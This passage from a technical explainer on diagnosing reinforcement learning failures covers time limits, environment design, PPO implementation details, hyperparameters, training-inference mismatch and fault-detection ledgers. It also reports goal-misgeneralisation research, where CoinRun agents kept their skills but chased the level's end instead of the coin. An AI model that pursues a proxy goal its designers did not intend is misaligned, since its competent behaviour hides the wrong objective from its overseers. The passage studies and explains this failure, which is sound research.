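This gives 91 for a 1,000-step limit, 67 for 200 and 34 for 50. A lower discount factor hides the fault. At 0.9, the correct value is 10, and the estimate with a 1,000-step limit is 9.9.

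When an agent can't observe how much time remains in an episode, the symptom may appear only after the agent has become good at the task. A robot that falls after 30 steps never reaches the time limit, so its value targets are correct. Pardo and colleagues compared standard PPO with a version that also received the remaining time, on 19 simulated control tasks with ten seeds each. On several tasks, the standard agents matched the time-aware ones at first and then levelled off. A developer who saw this might well lower the learning rate or enlarge the network instead of checking the observation.

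### Two repairs for a time limit

The fix depends on whether the time limit is part of the task. If it is, the agent needs to know how much time is left. In one of Pardo and colleagues' examples, an agent can wait for no reward or jump, which earns 1 and then −1 on every remaining step. With ten steps, jumping on the last earns 1, while jumping on the first earns 1 − 9 = −8. An agent that doesn't know the time does best by never jumping, which earns 0. This is state aliasing again, because the agent sees the same observation on step 1, when it should wait, and on step 10, when it should jump.

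If the timer is only a training convenience, the program should keep bootstrapping when it runs out. Pardo and colleagues showed the difference in a small grid where one corner pays 50, the opposite corner pays 20, each move costs 1, and the timer stops every episode after three steps. The reward function was the same in all three versions:

| How the program handles the timer | What the agent learns |
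|---|---|
| As a true ending, without showing the remaining time | Heads for the nearest goal, even if it can't get there in time |
| As a true ending, with the remaining time in the observation | Heads for the nearest goal if it can get there, otherwise stays put |
| As an interruption, with bootstrapping | Heads for the goal worth 50 |

An agent that stays put is behaving correctly if the task really lasts three steps, but has failed if the designers wanted it to find the best goal eventually. The same conflict arises with Hopper, the one-legged robot, which learned to throw itself forward just before the end when it received the remaining time as an input. This gains distance but leaves it on the ground. When the program treated the timer as an interruption, agents trained on episodes of a few hundred steps learned to hop for at least a million steps.

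A mishandled time limit can also make another component look faulty. In 2017, Shangtong Zhang and Richard Sutton showed that a replay memory of the wrong size can badly slow down learning. Pardo and colleagues reproduced this in one of their grid worlds, where performance fell quickly as the memory grew. When they changed the program to keep bootstrapping at the time limit, memory size made almost no difference. Older steps in the memory come from a time when the agent reached the limit more or less often than it does now, so they are misleading about how episodes end. A developer could have improved the agent by shrinking the memory and concluded that the memory was at fault. This result comes from one grid world, so memory size may still matter for other reasons elsewhere.

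Reda and colleagues confirmed that bootstrapping at time limits helps TD3, an actor-critic algorithm. The gains were largest for Ant and HalfCheetah, which reach the time limit more often than robots that fall over easily.

### When losing a life ends the episode

Many Atari games give the player several lives, and the programmer can choose whether losing one ends the episode. This choice can change the best action even though the game and its points stay the same. Suppose an agent with a spare life and a discount factor of 0.99 earns 1 per step, and can make a move that earns 5 but loses a life. If losing the life ends the episode, the move is worth 5, compared with 100 for playing safely. If the episode continues, the move is worth $5 + 0.99 \times 100 = 104$, so the agent should make it.

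Castro trained DQN with and without ending the episode when the agent loses a life, using five seeds per version, and found that the choice can have a large effect on performance. By default, Dopamine and Gymnasium let the episode continue after a lost life, while CleanRL and Stable-Baselines3 end it. A developer who moves an agent from Dopamine to CleanRL without checking this setting has changed the task, but may blame CleanRL's version of DQN for any drop in performance. The logged return can also change. If a program logs each life as an episode, an agent that scores 100 points per life in a game with three lives will show a return of 100 instead of 300.

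### Starting poses, control frequency and falls

In 2020, Reda and colleagues noted that researchers had paid far more attention to training algorithms than to environment design. They trained simulated walking robots with TD3, changing one part of the environment at a time and using ten seeds per version.

Reda and colleagues trained robots that normally start each episode in almost the same pose. Walker2D, a two-legged robot, reached a return of 2,459 from this pose. When its starting joint angles could vary over 30% of their full range, the same agents averaged only 644, while agents trained with the varied starts reached 2,358. With the full range, agents trained on the narrow start got 10 and those trained on varied starts got 585. But training on the narrow start did no harm for HalfCheetah (2,118 compared with 2,002). Reda and colleagues suggest this robot is so stable that it soon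 settles into similar positions from almost any start.

The learning curves would mislead a developer. Agents trained from a narrow range of starting poses usually learn faster and finish with a higher return, because they face an easier problem. Their weakness appears only when somebody starts the robot in an unfamiliar pose.

Control frequency, meaning how often the agent picks a new action, also clearly affected performance. Agents did best on Walker2D and Hopper when they chose a new action at every step, on Ant when the program repeated each action twice, and on a simulated humanoid when it repeated each action three or four times. Control frequency can also interact with the discount factor. With a discount of 0.99 per decision, a reward 400 simulator steps away counts for $0.99^{400} \approx 0.02$ of its value if the agent decides at every step. If each action lasts four steps, the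 same reward is 100 decisions away and counts for $0.99^{100} \approx 0.37$. A developer who changes only the control frequency might therefore credit it with an improvement that comes from giving distant rewards more weight.

Ending an episode when the robot falls can also interact with the reward. Suppose an untrained robot loses 0.1 points per step for the energy it uses. With a discount of 0.99, it loses about 10 points if it stays up for 1,000 steps but less than 1 if it falls after ten, so falling early avoids most of the penalty. Designers counter this with a survival bonus for each step upright. When Reda and colleagues tried bonuses of 0, 1 and 5 for Walker2D, only the bonus of 1 worked well. With no bonus, the robot fell forwards, and with a bonus of 5, it stood still. Changing the bonus would repair the agent, but the fault arises from the combination of the reward and the rule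 for ending an episode.

### Memorising the answers

If every episode starts in the same state and nothing in the environment is random, an agent can succeed by repeating a fixed sequence of actions. For example, if the robot that couldn't read parcel labels always receives parcels in the order north, south, south, north, and it knows the step number, it can learn "left, right, right, left" and average 1 instead of 0.5. The encoding is still faulty, but the environment hides the fault completely until the order changes.

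Atari consoles are deterministic, so agents trained on them could exploit this by memorising sequences of actions. According to Castro, DQN training therefore began each episode with a random number of idle actions, up to 30. Later researchers introduced "sticky actions", where the environment sometimes repeats the agent's previous action instead of the new one. These changes make memorised sequences less reliable, so the agent has to use what it observes.

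### A coin that was always on the right

Varied levels prevent an agent from memorising a route, but they may share a pattern that lets it succeed for the wrong reason. Researchers built CoinRun, a platform game with computer-generated levels, to test whether agents can handle levels they haven't seen. *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) describes levels in which the agent starts at the far left and a single coin, the only source of reward, lies at the far right. An agent that tries to reach the right-hand end therefore earns as much as one that tries to get the coin.

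Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained PPO agents on such levels and then moved the coin to random reachable places. The agents still avoided obstacles skilfully, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. The paper calls this goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent keeps its abilities in a new environment but pursues a different goal than its designers intended.

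The success rate alone doesn't reveal the problem. In *CoinRun* (2023), an agent trained on 100,000 levels for 200 million steps got the relocated coin in 59.13% of test levels. A program that moved and jumped to the right at random got it in 55.50%, because the path to the right often runs into the coin. The trained agent's small advantage may come from dodging monsters and lava. Langosco and colleagues accounted for this skill by calculating how often an agent that couldn't see the coin would hit it anyway. Their agents missed the coin slightly less often than such an agent would, so they may have had a weak preference for it.

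When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin randomly in just 2% of the training levels, agents went for it far more often in tests. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the experiment and found that agents trained with coins anywhere in the rightmost 20% of a level learned to find them anywhere. Agents needed more variety in a maze. Those trained to find cheese in the top right corner kept heading there when the cheese was elsewhere, and they relied on location until training spread the cheese over quite a large area.

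### Reward, data or learner?

The CoinRun reward function matches its specification, since it gives 10 for the coin and nothing for anything else. It also passes Ng's comparison of two trajectories, because a person who fetches the coin gets a higher return than an agent that runs past it. Langosco and colleagues use this to distinguish goal misgeneralisation from a wrong reward. An agent that exploits a wrong reward function gets a high return, whereas the CoinRun agent gets a low one once the coin moves. Rewarding the agent for reaching the end of the level instead wouldn't change training, because with the coin always at the end, both versions give the same reward at the same moment.

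The training data is one location of the failure under the repair definition, since changing 2% of the levels greatly reduced it. But the data allowed both the right goal and the wrong one without favouring the wrong one, and something in the network or the training algorithm led the agent to choose the end of the level. Langosco and colleagues expect agents to prefer goals that are simpler to recognise or that provide more frequent feedback. In another of their mazes, agents that had learned to find a yellow line had to choose between a yellow gem and a red line. They chose the gem 89% of the time, so they had learned to look for the colour rather than the shape.

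Different parts of one agent can learn different wrong goals. In CoinRun, the value function gave high values near the end of the level, whether or not a coin was visible, and the highest values at the wall where the coin normally lies. When Langosco and colleagues made that wall passable, the policy went straight through it in all 114 cases, leaving the place the value function rated highest. A developer who examined only the value function would conclude that the agent's goal was to reach the wall.

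A different learning algorithm might therefore fix the agent without any change to the training levels. *CoinRun* describes an algorithm called ACE that went back for the coin in a situation where the standard agent got stuck. Unlike the standard agent, ACE had continued learning in the test levels, though without rewards, so the experiment doesn't show how much the algorithm contributed by itself.

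The evidence is strongest for repairing the data, which also takes little effort. But a developer can move 2% of the coins only after noticing that all the coins are on the right, and when an agent scores well in training, the developer has no reason to check where the coins are.

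## Training algorithm, code and network architecture as causes that are mistaken for one another

When PPO or DQN fails on a task, the fault could be in the published equations, the program that implements them, the settings, or the neural network. All four affect every update to the policy, so a fault in one can produce much the same learning curve as a fault in another.

### What the equations leave open

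PPO's objective specifies how to compare an action's new and old probabilities, but not the network's initial weights, the scale of the rewards, or whether the learning rate should fall during training. Two programs can follow the same equations, fill these gaps differently, and produce very different agents. Neither program has a fault under the specification definition. Under the repair definition, the code is a location of the failure if another implementation of the same equations succeeds. The algorithm is a location if different equations succeed with the rest of the code unchanged.

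Developers who use a public library's implementation unmodified can still mistake a problem in its code for a problem with the algorithm. *On the Mistaken Assumption of Interchangeable Deep Reinforcement Learning Implementations* (2025) tested five popular implementations of PPO on 56 environments. Three of them reached superhuman performance in 50% of their trials, while the other two did so in less than 15%. Those three also differed significantly from one another in nine environments. A team that picked one of the weaker two might well conclude that PPO can't handle its task.

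### Nine additions to PPO

The best-known attempt to separate an algorithm from its code dates from 2020. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Implementation Matters in Deep Policy Gradients*, compared PPO with its forerunner TRPO. Both try to keep each new policy close to the previous one, TRPO with an explicit limit and PPO with clipping. OpenAI's public code for PPO also contained nine additions that the PPO paper mentions barely or not at all:

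- limiting how far the value estimate moves in one round of training
- dividing rewards by the spread of a running discounted sum of rewards
- choosing the initial weights by a special scheme, scaled layer by layer
- lowering the learning rate during training, on some tasks
- clipping rewards, usually to between −5 and 5 or −10 and 10
- normalising observations
- clipping observations
- using the hyperbolic tangent as the activation function between layers
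- limiting the overall size of each gradient step

Some of these depend on each other. The code for limiting the value estimate uses this loss:

$$\max\big[(V - V_{\text{target}})^2,\ (\mathrm{clip}(V, V_{\text{old}} - 0.2, V_{\text{old}} + 0.2) - V_{\text{target}})^2\big]$$

Suppose the old estimate is 5 and the target is 10. Once the new estimate passes 5.2, the larger of the two terms stays at $(5.2 - 10)^2 = 23.04$, so moving closer to 10 doesn't reduce the loss any further in that round. In the earlier example, where the robot earns 1 for every step it stays upright, the true value is 100. An estimate that starts at 0 and moves 0.2 per round needs 500 rounds to reach it, or about a million steps at the 2,048 steps per round that Engstrom and colleagues used. If reward scaling shrinks all values a hundredfold, five rounds are enough. A developer who removed only the reward scaling could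 therefore see the value function learn very slowly and blame its learning rate.

Reward scaling, which divides rewards by their spread, can also hide a fault in the reward function. In the grid study, participant P20 submitted rewards about a hundred times larger than ones that had worked, and DDQN failed with them. Scaling cancels a factor of 100, because the spread grows by the same factor.

Engstrom and colleagues tested all 16 combinations of the first four additions on two simulated robots, with five seeds each and a separate search for the best learning rate. Reward scaling, the initial weights and the falling learning rate each made a significant difference, and PPO needed all three to reach its highest return.

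### PPO and TRPO with and without the additions

To find out whether PPO's advantage came from its clipping or from the additions, Engstrom and colleagues also removed the additions from PPO and gave equivalent ones to TRPO. They trained at least 80 agents for each figure below. The last column applies the earlier formula for an interaction:

| Task | TRPO, plain | PPO, plain | TRPO with additions | PPO with additions | Interaction |
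|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker2d | 2,791 | 2,735 | 3,050 | 3,292 | +298 |
| Hopper | 2,043 | 2,142 | 2,466 | 2,513 | −52 |
| Humanoid | 586 | 674 | 1,030 | 806 | −312 |

On Walker2d, standard PPO scores 501 points higher than plain TRPO, but without its code additions PPO does slightly worse than TRPO. A researcher who compared only standard PPO with plain TRPO would probably credit the gain to PPO's clipping. On each task, the largest effect of the additions was about two to four times the largest effect of switching algorithms.

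Because of the interactions, the 501 points cannot be divided uniquely between the algorithm and the code. If the researcher first switches from TRPO to PPO and then adds the code, the switch lowers the score by 56 points and the additions raise it by 557. In the opposite order, the additions raise it by 259 and the switch by 242. On Humanoid, the same switch raises the score by 88 points or lowers it by 224, depending on the order. Combining the published confidence intervals gives a margin of error of roughly 220 points for the Walker2d and Hopper interactions and 60 for Humanoid, so the Hopper interaction could easily be zero, but the other two are probably real.

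But the four versions weren't treated equally. PPO used a fixed package of additions from OpenAI's code, while TRPO's additions were chosen as part of the search for its settings. TRPO also got a schedule for its limit on policy changes, as a counterpart to PPO's falling learning rate. Part of TRPO's score of 1,030 on Humanoid may therefore come from more thorough tuning.

### Is the clipping needed?

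Schulman and colleagues found that PPO without clipping, or any other limit on how far each update could change the policy, did worse on average than a random policy. Engstrom and colleagues also removed the clipping, but searched for settings and additions that suited the unclipped version. This version scored 2,867 on Walker2d, 2,371 on Hopper and 831 on Humanoid. Standard PPO was clearly better only on Walker2d.

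In the published settings, the best learning rates for the unclipped policy were between a fifth and an eighth of those for standard PPO, which may explain the difference. Like clipping, a lower learning rate keeps a policy from changing abruptly, so it may have made clipping unnecessary. A developer who removed the clipping without lowering the learning rate could see training collapse and conclude that PPO can't work without clipping.

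Clipping doesn't strictly limit policy changes either. At the start of each round the new and old policies are identical, so every ratio is 1 and the first gradient step is the same as without clipping. Suppose that step raises an action's probability from 0.10 to 0.15. The ratio is now 1.5, above the limit of 1.2, but the clipped objective is flat there, so it provides no gradient to lower the probability again. How far the policy overshoots depends on the size of the step.

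On Humanoid, Engstrom and colleagues found ratios above the limit throughout training, with and without the additions. They also used the KL divergence to measure how much successive policies differed. It rose during training in plain PPO, but with the additions it peaked halfway through and then fell. A developer who noticed the policy changing too fast would naturally check the clipping code, and could find it correct while the real cause was a learning rate that never falls.

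### Later evidence on code details

Later studies broadly support the finding that code details can matter as much as the choice of algorithm. *JumpStart Your Policy Learning with Lessons from 160,000 Training Runs* (Omi, Bae and colleagues, 2026) summarises two of them. Andrychowicz and colleagues varied more than 50 implementation choices across tens of thousands of agents trained online, on data the agents collected themselves. They found that details such as initial policy weights and observation normalisation could matter as much as the algorithm. Kang and colleagues varied 20 choices in algorithms that learn from fixed data, and found that the effects depended strongly on the dataset.

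The same change can help one algorithm and harm another. *RLDiscover* (Li, Ge and colleagues, 2026) cites Andrychowicz and colleagues for the finding that reusing each batch of data more often can help PPO but hurt a plain policy gradient method, which has no clipping. So clipping may still help by allowing more passes over each batch, even if a careful search can find settings that work without it.

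Li and colleagues had a language model rewrite parts of online algorithms, including soft actor-critic (SAC), which rewards an agent for varying its actions as well as for doing the task. On HalfCheetah, the rewrites raised the average return of their own version of SAC by 78%, from 5,094 to 9,054. When they started from the public CleanRL version, the average rose only from 11,002 to 11,065. Their own version still scored lower after rewriting than the unmodified CleanRL version, so some of its gain may have made up for weaknesses in the starting code. The two starting programs kept their own settings and network sizes, so the gap between them doesn't measure the effect of the code alone.

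### Settings that pass for algorithms

A hyperparameter is a number or option that a developer sets before training, such as the learning rate or the number of layers. *On the consistency of hyper-parameter selection in value-based deep reinforcement learning* (Obando-Ceron, Araújo and colleagues, 2024) describes how one set of hyperparameters made an algorithm look outdated. Rainbow, an improved version of DQN, was built for long training on Atari games. In 2019, the designers of a new algorithm, SiMPLe, introduced a test that allowed an agent only 100,000 actions per game, and SiMPLe beat Rainbow on it. Another team then retuned Rainbow for short training, for instance by updating the network after every step instead of every fourth, and beat SiMPLe. Rainbow had lost because of its settings, and replacing the algorithm was only one way to improve the result.

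Obando-Ceron and colleagues then tested how well settings carry over. They varied 12 hyperparameters for two online agents, the retuned Rainbow and a variant of DQN, on 26 Atari games with five seeds each. Including short runs and runs a hundred times longer, this came to about 108,000 training runs. For each hyperparameter, they ranked the possible values by performance, treating overlapping results as ties, and measured how much the ranking changed between conditions:

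$$\text{THC} = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m} \frac{\text{highest rank}_j - \text{lowest rank}_j}{m-1}$$

where $m$ is the number of values tested. Suppose three batch sizes rank 1, 2, 3 in one game and 3, 2, 1 in another. The differences are 2, 0 and 2, and the score is $(1 + 0 + 1)/3 = 0.67$. Identical rankings give 0.

In a study of two related agents on one family of games, the best settings mostly carried over from one agent to the other, but mostly not from short runs to long ones or from game to game. The ranking of batch sizes for Kangaroo was nearly the reverse of the ranking for Gopher. One of the least consistent settings between short and long runs was a small constant in the optimiser that is meant mainly to prevent numerical errors, so few developers would suspect it. Although the study is narrow, it shows how a developer who copies settings that worked on one game could see the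 algorithm fail on the next.

The number of hyperparameters has also grown. *A Method for Evaluating Hyperparameter Sensitivity in Reinforcement Learning* (Adkins, Bowling and White, 2024) counts 16 in DQN and 25 in Rainbow, excluding network size. It defines an algorithm's sensitivity as how much its average score improves when it is tuned separately for each environment instead of using the best shared configuration. Suppose configuration A scores 1.0 in one environment and 0.2 in another, B scores 0.3 and 0.9, and C scores 0.7 in both. Separate tuning gives an average of 0.95, and the best shared configuration, C, gives 0.7, so the sensitivity is 0.25.

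Adkins and colleagues used 4.3 million online runs to test ways of normalising numbers in PPO, across five simulated robots and 625 combinations of settings. They measured sensitivity as the score with settings tuned for each robot minus the score with the best single combination shared by all five. Three of the methods rescale the advantages, and all three raised both the tuned score and the sensitivity. With two of them, sensitivity rose more than the tuned score did, so the best shared combination must have scored lower than in plain PPO. The same code therefore improves results for a developer who tunes each task separately but worsens them for one who uses the same settings for every task.

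### Tuning with fixed data

The problem also arises when agents learn from fixed data. Omi and colleagues trained 162,864 policies with ten algorithms on 114 datasets. For 731 combinations of algorithm and dataset, they compared how much performance varied between hyperparameter settings and between random seeds. Settings caused more variation in 92% of the combinations, or 83% when outlying settings were excluded. Among the best quarter of settings, the two caused about the same amount of variation, so the 92% figure partly reflects how many poor settings the search included.

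Developers usually start from a library's default settings. On a scale where a random policy scores 0 and the policy that produced the data scores 1, six algorithms averaged 0.47 over the middle half of the results with these defaults and 0.93 after full tuning. Defaults based on the best settings from other environments scored 0.70. Tuning also changed the algorithms' ranking. With published settings, the algorithm BCQ did better than IQL across 49 datasets, but IQL did better after tuning.

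Developers who tune only the learning rate may miss the setting that matters most. On continuous control tasks, such as moving robot joints, the setting most strongly associated with performance was the discount factor for BCQ and the number of hidden units for Decision Transformer, which predicts actions from past steps and a desired return. Searches of 25 to 50 trials found most of the possible improvement on these tasks, but the ranking of the algorithms took more trials to settle.

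Omi and colleagues also checked whether a mistake in their own code explained one algorithm's poor results. CQL came last of the ten algorithms on continuous control but third on Atari. They ran the original CQL code on many of the same datasets, with its published settings or tuning advice, and it performed about as well as their version. An ordinary coding mistake is therefore unlikely, but the cause could still be the algorithm, its fit to these datasets, or a setting outside their search.

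Settings can also interact. Kong, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing RL Generalizability in Robotics through SHAP Analysis of Algorithms and Hyperparameters*, trained 9,600 agents online in one of two robot simulators and tested them in the other. They estimated interactions with Shapley values, a game-theory measure that averages a component's contribution over every possible order of adding the components. For the Walker2d figures above, the Shapley value of switching to PPO would be 93 points, the average of −56 and 242.

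The learning rate and the discount factor interacted strongly in DDPG, an actor-critic algorithm, but hardly at all in the other three algorithms. DDPG agents with a low learning rate and a high discount factor lost more than 400 points when they moved to the other simulator, while those with a high learning rate and a low discount factor lost almost nothing. This doesn't show which combination produces a good agent, because Kong and colleagues analyse the difference in return between the two simulators, not the return itself, and an agent that never learned to walk would also lose almost nothing.

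### Value estimates that grow without limit

An algorithm can be correct, with sensible settings, and still fail because of how the network shares information between states. Suppose a tiny network has a single weight $w$ and estimates the value of state A as $w$ and of state B as $2w$. A always leads to B, B always leads to an exit, and neither step earns a reward, so both true values are 0. With $w = 1$, a discount factor of 0.99 and a learning rate of 0.1, training on the step from A changes the weight by

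$$0.1 \times (0.99 \times 2 - 1) = 0.098$$

The update is meant to bring A's estimate closer to B's, but it raises B's estimate by twice as much, so the target moves further away. Each repetition multiplies $w$ by 1.098, and $w$ exceeds 100 after 50 repetitions. Training on the step from B, where the target is 0, multiplies $w$ by 0.6. If the program uses both steps equally often, the estimates shrink towards 0, as they should. If it uses the step from A at least six times as often, they grow without limit. This could happen with a fixed dataset in which most recordings stop at B.

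Researchers call this combination the deadly triad: a network that shares weights between states (function approximation), bootstrapping, and data that doesn't match the policy's own experience (off-policy data). The developer could repair the example by removing any one of them, which would mean storing a separate number for each state, training on actual returns instead of estimates, or using the two steps equally often. By the repair definition, the network, the algorithm and the data are all locations of the failure.

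Lowering the learning rate only slows the growth, even though the symptom looks like a rate that is too high. At a rate of 0.01, the weight takes about 480 updates to reach the same size, and a developer who stopped after 50 would think the problem was solved. A target network, the older copy of the network from which DQN computes its targets, may not help either. In this example, the weight settles at 1.98 times its value in the copy, so it nearly doubles with every refresh. Refreshing the copy less often would delay the divergence and make the refresh interval look like the cause.

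### Repairing an algorithm by changing the network

A normalisation layer rescales the numbers passing through a network. If a layer in the example divided each state's features by their overall size before computing a value, A and B would both get the estimate $w$. Each update on A's step would then multiply the weight by 0.999, so the weight would shrink instead of exploding, with no change to the algorithm or the data. In a network with only one feature, this also makes A and B indistinguishable, as capping the spacecraft's positions did. With many features, states can still differ in the proportions between their features.

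Algorithms for fixed data often address unreliable value estimates by changing the learning rule. CQL deliberately keeps its estimates low, and BCQ restricts the agent to actions similar to those in the data. ReBRAC changes both the rule and the network. Omi and colleagues describe it as an earlier algorithm with added normalisation layers, a deeper value network, a higher discount factor and separate penalties for the policy and the value function. If ReBRAC outperforms the earlier algorithm, the comparison alone doesn't show whether the network or the learning rule caused the improvement.

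The normalisation methods that Adkins and colleagues tested work on observations, advantages and value targets, outside the network's layers. Their finding that advantage normalisation makes PPO harder to tune is therefore little evidence about the effects of normalisation layers.

### Units that stop responding

Networks can also lose the ability to learn during training, a problem called loss of plasticity. One common cause is that units which output 0 for negative inputs get stuck at 0. Suppose a unit receives an observation $x$ between 0 and 1 and outputs $\max(0, x + b)$, with $b = 0$ at first. A faulty value target is then 100 below the network's estimate. If the unit's output feeds directly into the estimate and the learning rate is 0.05, a single update lowers $b$ by 5. The unit now outputs 0 for every observation, and later training can't reactivate it because small changes in $b$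 no longer affect its output.

Units in supervised networks can also stop responding, but a reinforcement learning agent keeps changing its own data and targets, so it has to keep learning for much longer. If many units stop responding, the learning curve levels off, as it would with too little exploration. Raising the learning rate to restart learning can make more units stop responding.

The damage can also outlast its cause. Suppose a developer corrects the faulty target and resumes training from the saved network. The agent still doesn't improve because the dead units remain, so the developer may discard a correct fix. To check for this, the developer could train the saved network and a fresh one on the same stored observations with fixed targets. If only the fresh network learns the targets, the reward function and exploration can't explain the difference, because the test involves neither.

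Normalisation layers can also reactivate units that have stopped responding. If three units receive −5, −4 and −3, all of them output 0. A layer that subtracts their average turns the inputs into −1, 0 and 1, and the third unit responds again. A developer might then credit the new layer with fixing the problem, even though the fix was needed only because of a faulty target.

Obando-Ceron and colleagues suggest that changing data and targets may be one reason the best settings for short runs differ from those for long runs. Loss of plasticity would fit that pattern, but their experiments don't isolate it, and other effects of longer training could also produce it.

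### Two programs that disagree about a language model

Training a language model with reinforcement learning usually involves two separate programs. A fast generation engine writes the replies, one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and a training engine calculates the updates. Both load the same weights, so they should assign the same probability to every token. *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes the differences between their probabilities to low-level computing routines, numerical precision and the order in which the programs add numbers.

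The order of additions matters because computers round after each operation. In the 16-bit format bfloat16, common in language models, 256 + 1 rounds back to 256. Adding 1 to 256 twice therefore gives 256, while adding the ones together first gives 258. Real programs often add in higher precision and make smaller errors, but these can build up over many layers. These errors matter more in mixture-of-experts models, which use scores to send each token to a few of many subnetworks, because a tiny difference in the scores can change which subnetworks are chosen.

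*LongCat-Next* (2026), a report on a model that represents several kinds of data as tokens, describes a surge in gradient size and a sharp rise in entropy, meaning that the model's choices became much more random. A developer who saw these symptoms would probably suspect the training algorithm and lower the learning rate or tighten the clipping.

The LongCat-Next team traced the collapse of whole sequences to a few tokens, or even one, in each. The generation engine might give such a token a probability above 0.4 while the training engine gave it as little as 0.01. For the other tokens in the sequence, the two probabilities differed by around 0.001 on average. In a reply of 1,000 tokens, one such token would raise the average difference only from 0.0010 to 0.0014, so a developer who monitored the average would miss it. *Diagnosing Training Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning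 via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) reports the same pattern, with a small average difference per batch but a largest difference of 1.0, the maximum possible.

PPO's ratio doesn't necessarily reveal the problem. *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch* splits the full correction into two parts:

$$\frac{\pi_{\text{now}}}{q} = \frac{\pi_{\text{now}}}{p} \times \frac{p}{q}$$

Here $q$ is the probability from the generation engine, $p$ is the training engine's probability for the same weights, and $\pi_{\text{now}}$ is the training engine's probability after any updates. The first factor is PPO's usual ratio and the second measures the mismatch. For the token above, $p/q = 0.01/0.4 = 0.025$. If the program uses only the first factor, the ratio starts at exactly 1, as it would with no mismatch, even though the generation engine samples the token 40 times as often as the training engine would.

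Finding the cause therefore required a comparison outside the training algorithm. *Diagnosing Training Inference Mismatch* used the training engine to recalculate the probabilities of tokens that the generation engine had produced. Both engines had the same weights, so the learning rate and clipping can't explain a difference between their probabilities. At some positions, the two engines even gave the highest probability to different tokens. The paper also uses a reference without any mismatch, which makes it possible to test whether removing the mismatch prevents collapse. If a run still collapses without the mismatch, the collapse must have another cause.

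The LongCat-Next team checked whether disagreement between the engines was linked to the symptoms by counting the samples in each batch with at least one token on which the engines differed by more than 0.4. This count rose together with the entropy and the gradients. But the causation could run the other way, since an unstable model might also produce more tokens on which the engines disagree. The team's attempted fixes are more informative. Some delayed the explosion by only a few training steps, while strict filtering kept the noisy data out of training.

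Filtering does not remove the numerical difference between the two engines that produced the bad tokens. Multiplying each token's update by $p/q$ would keep the data and reduce the bad token's weight to a fortieth, but *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* points out that this corrects only the choice of that token. If it is the tenth token in a reply of 1,000, the 990 tokens after it continue from text that the training engine's policy would rarely have produced, and they keep nearly their full weight.

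## Tests and tools that narrow down the location of a fault

Researchers found the mismatch between the two language-model engines by comparing numbers inside the training run, without judging the finished model. Many useful debugging tests similarly isolate one part of the system and have a correct result that a developer can work out in advance. But developers usually start testing only when something looks wrong, and many faults leave the learning curve looking normal.

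### Faults that a learning curve misses

The environment and the training program often run separately, sometimes on different machines, and exchange observations, actions and rewards at every step. In *Detecting Silent Faults at the Environment–Trainer Boundary in Reinforcement Learning*, Gou and Lu (2026) corrupted this exchange while training PPO agents on HalfCheetah, Hopper, Pendulum (a motor has to swing a pole upright and hold it there) and Pusher (a robot arm has to push an object to a goal). They injected 23 kinds of fault on Hopper and 21 on each of the other tasks. Some faults replaced an observation, action or reward with zeros, with the previous step's value, or with the value from a neighbouring copy of the environment. Others rounded numbers, falsely reported that an episode had ended, or skipped a step. A fault could affect one value in the whole run, up to 10% of values,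 or every value. They trained each version with three seeds, for a total of 900 runs.

Gou and Lu checked the learning curves in two ways. The first check required the return to rise by a set amount during training, such as 500 points on Pendulum. It caught at most one run in ten on any task unless every value was wrong, and even then it missed more than half the runs on each task. The second check flagged a run if its final return was more than three standard deviations from the average of ten fault-free seeds, and it caught at most 21% of runs.

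Ordinary variation between seeds hides faults that change a single value. On HalfCheetah, these faults moved the final return by a median of 85 points, while the standard deviation between fault-free seeds was 146. A run would have to end about 438 points, or three standard deviations, from the average to look abnormal.

A fault can even make the log look perfect. In Pendulum, rewards are never positive, and most of the penalty is for holding the pole away from upright, so the best possible return is 0. When a fault replaced every reward with zero, the log showed this perfect score throughout training, although the agents had learned nothing useful and scored between −1,196 and −1,639 in a clean copy of the environment. The check for a rising return caught this fault, because a return that starts at 0 can't rise by 500, but a developer who looked only at the final return would have missed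 it.

Most faults that escaped the curve checks did little harm to the policy. Gou and Lu ran each trained policy for 50 episodes in a fault-free environment. Of the 728 faulty runs that had passed both curve checks, only five scored more than three standard deviations below the fault-free runs, and those five may just have had unlucky seeds. The curve checks had flagged all 106 of the other runs that scored this low. On these tasks, the learning curve was a good guide to whether a fault had damaged the policy, but not to whether the program was correct.

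The result may not carry over to tasks with rare rewards. All four tasks give a reward at every step, so one wrong value hardly matters. If a robot arm earns a reward for pressing a button and does so by accident in one episode out of 10,000, losing that reward could erase its only success. Gou and Lu also didn't test algorithms with a replay memory, which could reuse a wrong value many times.

Even a fault that doesn't affect the policy can mislead researchers. In version 1.3 of Gymnasium, a widely used library of environments, one setting caused the log to omit the first reward of every episode except the first in each environment. Gou and Lu demonstrated this using a five-step episode with rewards of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5. The return should have been 15, but the log showed 14 for four of the six episodes. If researchers comparing two algorithms used this setting for only one of them, the missing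 reward would look like a difference in performance.

### Keeping a record on each side

Gou and Lu kept what they call a step ledger to catch such faults. A recorder wrapped around each environment stored the observations and rewards that the environment produced and the actions it received. Another recorder, on the training side, stored the observations and rewards that the trainer received and the actions it sent. If the environment's record shows a reward of −3.2 at step 4,017 and the trainer's record shows 0, the developer knows which value changed and at which step, and has to search only the code between the two recorders.

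Gou and Lu used the ledger on every task except HalfCheetah. It caught all 585 faulty runs, identified the first changed value in each, and raised no false alarms in 81 runs without a fault in the exchange. The perfect score is less surprising because they define this kind of fault as a difference between the two records. The experiment does show that the comparison works in practice and adds little training time, with a median increase of 3% on Pendulum.

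A ledger can't reveal a fault that affects both records equally. If a programmer types a plus sign instead of a minus sign in a collision penalty, both sides record the same wrong reward. If an encoding leaves out a parcel's label, both sides record the same incomplete observation. Matching records therefore rule out a fault in the exchange, but not in the reward function, the encoding or the training algorithm.

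The ledger can also find faults that are currently harmless. In 12 Hopper runs, the fault changed only the observation at the moment the robot fell. The PPO program ignores that observation when an episode truly ends, so these runs produced exactly the same network weights as the fault-free runs. Another training program might use the observation, and a developer who switched to it would probably blame the new program for the resulting failure.

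### Planting faults to see whether tests notice

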